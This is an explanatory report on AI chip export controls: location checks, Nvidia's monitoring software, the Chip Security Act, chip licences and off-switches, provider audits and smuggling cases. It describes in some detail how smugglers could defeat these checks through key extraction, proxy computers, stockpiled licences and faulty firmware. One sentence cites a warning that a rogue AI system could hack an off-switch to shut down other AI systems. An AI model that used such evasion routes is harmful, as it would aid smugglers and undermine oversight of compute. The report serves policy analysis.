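A chip that really is in Malaysia may reply slowly because the network is busy. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since every reply sets a valid upper limit on the chip's distance. If one reply in ten is fast enough to rule out China, and the delays are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

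The time the chip takes to sign its reply also makes it look farther away. The server should subtract only the shortest time in which any such chip could sign. If it subtracts more, a chip that signs faster than expected will seem closer than it is.

The method works poorly near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a chip's reply within about 1.4 ms to rule out a move across the border, or 0.9 ms if the signal could travel by radio. Few chips could reply that fast unless they were in the same city as the server.

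A smuggler who extracts a chip's private key can put the key in a computer next to the landmark server, and that computer will reply on time while the chip is in Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software and firmware versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would probably need much more research. It argues that the software and firmware versions would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is persuasive if each chip takes separate physical work to break. If one software flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, faking thousands of locations might take little more work than faking one.

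Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that operators can fairly easily route location signals through proxies or disable them. The objection about proxies applies much more to checks based on internet addresses than to checks based on signal delay. Disabling is a real problem, because a chip that sends no signal may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a ship. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay checks reveal little before a data centre switches the chips on, and proposes using them as a first alarm that leads to a video or on-site inspection.

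Hoefer's other main objection is that a location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. At Skerry, the Norwegian data centre from an earlier section, every chip could pass a location check while Brae used hundreds of them for its owners in Shenzhen. Location checks therefore help enforce the rules on shipping chips, but they cannot replace questions about who rents them.

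### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some

Nvidia first presented its monitoring software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running well. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could do little against smuggling while it remained optional, because a smuggler could decline to install it.

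In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia had some leverage because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it publicly endorses partners and gives them preferred access to its chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners must enrol too.

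On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at an American server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

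How much the requirement will achieve is unclear:

- **Coverage.** Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is a modest number, since Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud alone.
- **Method.** Nvidia has not explained how it will establish locations for audits, or when the requirement starts, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, citing The Register, reports that the software sends Nvidia a signed package of data that includes network delay. If a program on the customer's own server measured that delay, the customer might be able to alter the figure before anything signed it. A measurement by the landmark server would avoid this.
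- **Access to the data.** By default, customers do not have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). An auditor who sees only what the customer chooses to show may miss a chip that left last month.
- **Penalties.** TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated procedure or penalty for a company that fails to comply.

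The requirement may also miss the most common kind of smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chips, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor, in a country such as Malaysia, that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company has no data centre where it could install the software. Nvidia could still treat the missing reports as a warning. If a buyer receives 1,000 chips and none reports within, say, 60 days, an inspector should visit before the seller ships any more.

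### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the new duties will apply only if this one becomes law.

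The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

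The bill lets the department choose the mechanism. The options include inspections, "attestations" from companies and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An "attestation" here is a company's formal statement about where its chips are, which a dishonest company can falsify. Remote attestation instead relies on a key inside the chip.

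Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the bill's wording on inspections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and an operator that knows the date could move incriminating items or borrow chips to fill the gaps in its racks before the auditors arrive. Unannounced visits would make both harder, and inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 200 of 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Inspectors should have each sampled chip sign a nonce, since a borrowed chip has the wrong key.

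The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking newer chips is infeasible. Cost is also a weak objection, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that signals from the chip would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

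Others fear that the tracking could be used against the chips' owners. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", which Nvidia denies building. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes an earlier version of the bill, under which it should not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If that wording stays in the bill, the government could learn that a chip had reached Shenzhen but could not use the bill to require chipmakers to include an off switch. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

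## Chips that run only with a signed licence

Representative Foster plans a law that would move part of the authorisation check from people into the hardware. A specially designed chip would stop or slow down without a chip licence, which is a signed message separate from an export licence. A smuggler could still carry such a chip to Shenzhen, but it would stop working when its last licence ran out.

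*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls refusing to renew a time-limited licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls every cable that leads to it and can block a stop signal. Disconnecting the chip doesn't help a smuggler, because the chip needs new licences to keep running.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Many of the necessary parts exist, such as chips that reject unsigned firmware, and some companies already sell hardware that needs a licence key. But nobody has shown that the parts would work together against an owner who is trying to defeat them.

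### One licence cycle

Suppose that Alder, the American provider from earlier sections, owns a chip of this kind and that a government agency issues the licences. A typical cycle, combining features of several designs, would go like this:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a nonce and sends it to the agency through Alder's server, together with the chip's identity number.
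2. The agency looks up the chip in its register. It checks that Alder still owns the chip, that no inspector has reported it missing, and that no order against Alder is in force.
3. The agency signs a licence that contains the identity number, the nonce and an allowance.
4. Alder delivers the licence to the chip. It can use any channel, even a memory stick, because an altered licence will fail the next check.
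5. The chip checks the signature against the agency's public key, which the maker stored in the chip. It also checks the identity number and nonce, adds the allowance, and discards the nonce so that nobody can use the licence twice.
6. The chip counts down as it works. If the allowance reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops.

A licence can allow a set amount of time or a set amount of work. Measuring time requires a clock that the owner cannot tamper with. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, instead proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that drive a chip. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about seven days on a chip that runs at 1.65 billion cycles a second. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an owner could save up cycles by secretly leaving a chip unused, and suggests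 requiring usage reports.

In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 chips, all of them might need new licences at once. If the agency's computers signed 100 licences a second, the last chip would wait about 17 minutes.

### How the proposals differ

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every advanced data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimates that leading companies could harden the necessary technology against attack in 18 months to four years. It suggests starting with firmware on chips exported to countries where smuggling is likely, then adding casings that show signs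 of tampering, and finally casings that resist it.

The research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) in the same month. RAND aimed to make chips safe enough to exempt from some export controls. It called the licence scheme "offline licensing" and also proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance. A fixed set limits how large a model the owner can train, and nobody has to issue licences, but the chips will keep working for thieves who take the whole set.

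Petrie's 2024 design is a minimal version of offline licensing that might need only a firmware update. Nvidia's documents indicate that the H100 already rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed and prevents downgrades to older versions. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

His basic design uses numbered licences instead of nonces. The chip permanently records the highest number it has used and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. The H100 may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last for 100 weekly licences, or less than two years. Licences that are valid for longer would use up the memory more slowly, or the chip could use nonces instead.

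A firmware lock also depends on the maker never signing a faulty version. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. An owner who wanted to escape a licence scheme could install a faulty version of the firmware and refuse later updates.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a new chip to make physical attacks harder. Each block would check its own licences and control some essential function, such as routing data. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

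An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Disabling 5,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take 50 million delicate alterations. But one flaw in the design they share could let an attacker bypass every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. He describes no prototype, and a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

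Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the cryptographic keys and could also permanently disable the chip. The second processor could allow small jobs freely and require a licence only for very large training runs.

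This could catch the split training run from the section on identifying customers, in which Tarn trained half a model at provider A and finished it at provider B. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way for chips to attach a running count of operations to the data they send. The half-trained model would arrive at B with A's count attached. If Tarn removed the count, the chips at B could treat the model as unexplained outside data and hold it for, say, three months. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer that wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs, and the nine waits between them would add up to 27 months.

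FlexHEGs are also the most ambitious of these proposals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a development project costing $10 million to $100 million and suggests deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours putting the second processor beside the AI chip at first, because that is easier than redesigning the chip. Even a perfect flexHEG could not determine a user's purpose. A search for security flaws may involve the same computation whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

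### How long a licence should last

If a chip receives a seven-day licence and the agency refuses the next one, the chip can run for up to seven more days. In that time, 10,000 chips at the speed assumed in earlier sections would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.4 per cent of a large training run of 10²⁶ operations. But seven days is far too long if someone is using the chips to attack a hospital's computers, so the provider still needs the procedure for urgent stop orders.

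With shorter licences, chips stop sooner but depend more on the agency. The table assumes 100,000 chips that each renew just as their licence runs out, with renewals spread evenly over time.

| Length of licence | Longest a chip runs after a refusal | One signature every | Share of chips stopped by a two-day outage at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 seconds | All |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 seconds | 29% |
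| 90 days | 90 days | 78 seconds | 2% |

Chips could renew their licences early to survive an outage. If each chip renewed when two days of its seven-day licence remained, a two-day outage would stop none of them. But a chip that had just renewed would then have nine days left, so refusing to renew its licence again would take longer to stop it.

A computer can easily sign a licence every six seconds, but checking the requests is harder. If staff had to spend ten minutes resolving a query on 1 per cent of the 100,000 weekly requests, the agency would need about 167 hours of staff time a week, or nearly 1,200 if licences were daily and the share of queries stayed the same. The agency would therefore have to approve most requests automatically, and a smuggler whose chips were still registered to an honest-looking company would get licences too.

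Owners could also stockpile licences that do not depend on a fresh nonce. Someone with four unused seven-day licences for a chip could run it for 28 days after its current licence expires. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

Even rare renewal failures would matter to honest customers, because one stopped chip can interrupt a whole training run. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a run on 10,000 chips with weekly licences would be interrupted about once a week. Alder would need spare chips and an alarm that sounds well before any chip's allowance reaches zero.

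### Who holds the key

Control of the chips depends on the private key that signs their licences. Anyone who steals the key can license every smuggled chip that accepts its signatures, and whoever holds it can stop every chip by letting the licences expire.

The chipmaker would be the easiest choice to issue licences, since it already signs the firmware. Petrie argues against letting it decide who gets one, because refusing a customer would bring bad publicity. He would have the chipmaker deliver licences that a regulator had approved. In his firmware design, the chipmaker's key needs as much protection as the key that signs licences, because anyone who held it could sign firmware that ignored licences.

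A single government could decide faster, but every foreign buyer would depend on it. Chip licences would also change legal disputes. A company that receives a written order can keep operating while it challenges the order in court, though it risks penalties. If the government stops signing licences, the company has to win in court before its allowance runs out, which could be within a week.

Several governments could share control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which the chips' rules expire after a set period, such as three months. All the participating states would have to sign any new rules. If they could not agree, a majority could extend the old ones, so that one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Otherwise, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable its rivals'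 chips.

The right number of signatures for an extension is hard to choose. If three states take part and two must sign, those two can still threaten the third. If one signature is enough, a state could agree in public to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details. The report also mentions an argument for letting each state block an extension, because AI development would then need the consent of every major power.

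### Theft, loss and replacement

The table combines precautions from Petrie's 2025 paper with some further ones.

| Event | Effect | Precaution | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | The thief can license any chip that accepts it | Require several keys, and use different keys for each batch of chips | A thief who gets all the keys for one batch controls that batch |
| The holder loses the key | Nobody can issue licences, and the chips stop permanently | Keep encrypted backups in several places | Each backup is another copy to steal |
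| A government coerces the holder | The holder signs or refuses licences against its own judgement | Put the key holders in different countries | Their governments may act together |
| Communications fail | Chips stop as their allowances run out | Issue licences that last for days, and prepare to deliver them by satellite or on storage devices | A chip that the agency wants to stop also runs for days |

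If five holders have one key each and the chips require signatures from three, the system survives the loss of any two keys or the theft of any two. Requiring four signatures would mean a thief had to steal four keys instead of three, but the loss of two keys would then stop every chip.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could hack an off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems. The agency's signing computers would therefore need protection from AI systems as well as from human thieves.

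Replacing a stolen key in chips already sold is harder than protecting the key from theft. If the matching public key is in the firmware, the chipmaker can publish an update with a new one and block a return to the old version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes letting a set number of key holders approve changes to the list of holders, so the others could remove one whose key was copied. Honest owners would install the update, but a smuggler with the stolen key would not, and could keep signing licences for his own chips indefinitely.

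In Petrie's 2025 design, the public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can change them after manufacture. An attacker therefore cannot substitute his own key, but the maker must build in any spare keys at the start. If each batch of 50,000 chips has its own set of keys, a serious theft of signing keys would unlock 50,000 chips instead of millions.

### Kill switches and backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

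Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device meant to let the government hold copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls.

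Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this security argument, because it wanted to keep selling to China, but the argument is still serious. A single stolen key could defeat the whole scheme, and many companies' work could stop if one licence were refused by mistake. Splitting the key and using separate batches would reduce both risks, but wouldn't fix a design flaw shared by all the chips.

CNAS replies that chip licences need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. In the designs described here, the agency that issues licences can block the use of a chip but cannot read the owner's data. Petrie and colleagues also propose publishing the flexHEG design and letting outside experts inspect it and take sample chips apart. These are better answers to the charge of a hidden backdoor than to the charge of a kill switch, since Petrie himself calls his design an off-switch. A Chinese buyer would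 have little reason to accept a switch controlled by Washington, even if the design were public.

Even the licence requests could leak information. In Petrie's 2025 design, each chip sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, called nonces, with each request, and a dishonest chipmaker could hide encrypted data among them. With weekly licences, 100,000 chips could leak about one gigabyte a week. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 19 years, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit into a single request. The operator of a data centre with valuable secrets would therefore need to know how its chips generate nonces.

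### Hospitals and other users

If a hospital relies on a model that runs on Alder's chips, refusing a licence could harm patients who have nothing to do with the dispute. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips always keep some basic permissions, even after a licence ends. Small groups of chips could run anything, and larger groups could run programs that the authorities had approved as safe.

The exemption for small groups might not help a hospital that rents part of a large cluster. Alder would have to separate the hospital's chips from the rest and limit the traffic between them. Approving the hospital's program would work on a cluster of any size, but the approval would have to be permanent to protect the hospital. Someone might later find a dangerous use for the program. A flaw in the basic permissions would also be hard to fix, because owners who benefited from it could refuse the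 update.

Chips could slow down instead of stopping when their licence expires. If they ran at a tenth of their normal speed, the hospital might manage with slower answers, but a smuggler with 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000 at full speed. As calculated earlier, those could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 289 days. A lower speed would hinder the smuggler more, but it might make the hospital's system useless.

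### Chips already in use

A new hardware design doesn't affect chips that companies have already bought, but Petrie's firmware could in principle work on some of them. He suggests that governments compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Owners with a legitimate business would probably comply. Smugglers would have less reason to, because they have no warranty to lose and may never have bought directly from the manufacturer.

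This problem would shrink over time. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, licensed chips would provide half of the total after ten months and seven-eighths after thirty. But the old chips would still work, and at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A regulator would therefore still have to know where the large groups of old chips were.

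Chipmakers also need a reason to add the feature. CNAS suggests that the US government promise easier access to export markets for chips with approved security features. The rebuilding.tech proposal *conditional export controls on ai chips* would tie exports to such features and give companies longer to comply where secure hardware needs years of research. The Chip Security Act would not give chipmakers that reason if it keeps the wording against kill switches.

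A licensing law would also cover only the chips that the governments behind it could control. CNAS points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips is concentrated in a small number of allied countries, so only a few governments would have to agree. Petrie and colleagues concede that a country able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing chips that need no licence.

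## Supervising the providers and enforcing the rules

A provider can have an excellent written procedure and not follow it. TD Bank had a formal programme against money laundering, but when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, US prosecutors said it had left about 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. Chip licences might one day enforce some rules regardless of what a compute provider's staff do. Until then, regulators and customers need other ways to find out whether a provider makes the checks it claims to make.

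### How an outsider can test a provider

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to Alder, the American provider from earlier sections. If Alder chooses which customer files she reads, she will see only good ones. She should instead start from the machines and invoices and ask for the customer file behind each one. This exposes any account without a file. Then she should compare dates, since an ownership chart that Alder obtained in June cannot have justified access it granted in March. To catch any rewriting of the logs before she arrives, she can have Alder send her a fingerprint of each day's log that evening. If anyone edits the log later, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

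A log entry such as "called the court, order confirmed" doesn't prove that anyone made the call. The auditor can test whether staff check instructions by sending her own, with the consent of Alder's board but without warning the staff on duty. She might send a stop order from a look-alike government domain, a copy of an old signed message, and a request that exceeds an engineer's role. Each should concern an account she controls, so that a mistake harms nobody. She should also send valid orders, because otherwise a provider that refused everything would get a perfect score.

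Many such tests are needed. If Alder's staff obey one forged order in seven, they will still refuse 20 forgeries in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes a large test of this kind on firms that register companies for clients. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and wrote to about 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States, so a country's reputation was a poor guide to whether its firms complied.

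The regulator should also require Alder to report every forged order it obeyed, every customer it misidentified and every near miss. A large provider that reports no incidents all year has probably not been looking for them. But if each report brings a fine, providers will stop reporting, so the penalty for hiding a mistake has to be heavier than the penalty for making it. An auditor whom Alder chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. The regulator can avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging all providers a standard fee.

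### What a sample of accounts can find

Checking every account in depth would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample. Suppose Alder has 10,000 accounts and has misidentified the customer behind 2 per cent of them. A sample of 150 accounts has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these, by the same calculation as for the missing chips in the section on attestation. But the auditor may not recognise every misidentified customer in her sample. If she recognises a share r of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.02r)¹⁵⁰.

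| Share of misidentified customers she recognises | Chance that 150 accounts reveal at least one | Accounts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 149 |
| Half | 78% | 299 |
| One in ten | 26% | 1,497 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

A well-forged identity puts the auditor in the bottom row. She is reading the same passport, company extract and bank letter that satisfied Alder's staff, and the documents agree with each other because the forger made them agree. A front man is even harder to detect, because his documents are real and only his claim to own the company is false. A larger sample doesn't help with either. The auditor needs evidence that the customer did not supply, such as an extract she orders from the company register herself, a visit to the office, or the source of the payments.

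Random samples can also miss the accounts that matter most. Suppose 20 of Alder's customers use nine-tenths of its chips, and one of the 20 is a front for somebody else. A random sample of 150 from 10,000 accounts has a 1.5 per cent chance of including that customer. The auditor should examine all 20 in depth and sample the rest at random.

### The Megaspeed investigation

An auditor can also compare records kept by different parties. The allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rest partly on such a comparison. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 processors. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes both counts.

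Critics suspect that the missing processors went to China, but the processors could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November that the company had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired a law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its processors, The Straits Times reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

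Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the timeline from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement, issued on 16 November 2026, announced no charges.

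Blocking one company name may not have stopped the supply of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. If the report is right, a supplier that stops selling to a customer has to trace the customer's subsidiaries as carefully as a data centre has to trace its customers' owners.

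On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, and exporters will probably not get a licence to supply them. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says the listing followed criticism from lawmakers and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. In *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce officials told CBS News anonymously that the agency's own enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that its directors did nothing.

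The listing may still let Megaspeed lawfully obtain chips made abroad. In HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire, who once worked on export controls at the National Security Council, objects that BIS did not apply the rule that extends US controls to foreign-made products. This gap may matter less than he suggests, because the November rule on remote access separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where the listed firms are.

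By 1 December, prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia about Megaspeed and about a separate case involving servers made by the American company Supermicro. They regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*, and the investigations may end without charges.

### Prosecutions

The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. In another case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In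 Servers To China*). Most of these allegations remain unproven, but Epoch AI cites one plea deal covering 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China, in a case involving the company Hao Global.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes cases that follow the pattern in the section on attestation, with legitimate-looking buyers and relabelled goods. The buyer would pass a name check in such a case, because the company exists and the person who signs the order works there.

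Even a site visit can fail to prevent smuggling, because the buyer can move the servers after the inspector leaves. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI still includes the order's 2,400 chips in its table of alleged smuggling.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

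Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The median estimate for the actual number of chips is lower, at about 466,000, because some are newer and faster than an H100.

The researchers made two estimates and blended them:

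- They added up indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- They multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who import directly. This gave about 700,000.

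The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists find. Suppose that half of the 300,000 alleged chips reached China. If the detection rate is 80 per cent, the true total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 per cent and says that evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the choice.

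Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers told the truth. CNAS put the total for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure, and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method to count dealers. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would therefore affect all three.

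Customs records are a better cross-check because two governments keep them separately. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces goods through public records, counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. It found $13.4 million worth, which it says almost certainly understates the true volume.

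None of these figures includes Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries.

### Penalties, staff and budget

BIS reports that penalties for all export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total consists of $108 million in administrative penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The case against the software company Cadence accounts for $95 million of the administrative penalties. In 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, settled another case for $252 million. Those two cases concerned design tools and manufacturing equipment, so they are weak evidence of how BIS would punish a data centre that failed to check its customers.

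Smuggling remains profitable at these penalty levels. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. At a markup of $2.2 million a rack, the gross profit on about 150 racks would equal the total penalties BIS counted in 2025. If smugglers have a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed three times the profit for smuggling to lose money on average. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent, but only for people American prosecutors can reach.

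BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before shipment, so the rest could detect a diversion only after it had happened. Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the agency had 25 such officers, so each made an average of about 65 checks, on goods ranging from machine tools to AI chips.

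BIS employs fewer than 200 special agents to investigate violations. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that investigators had more leads than they could handle. He asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million for 2027. The plan, which Congress may not fund in full, includes 290 new agents, which would more than double their number, and over 65 officers abroad.

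Former officials estimate that the agency also lost up to 50 skilled employees over 18 months. The Atlantic reported in November that Commerce had assigned some of the agency's agents, typically three or four at a time, to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce confirmed the temporary assignments and cited credible threats against him (RedState, *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny*, 2026). It is unknown whether this delayed any smuggling cases. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

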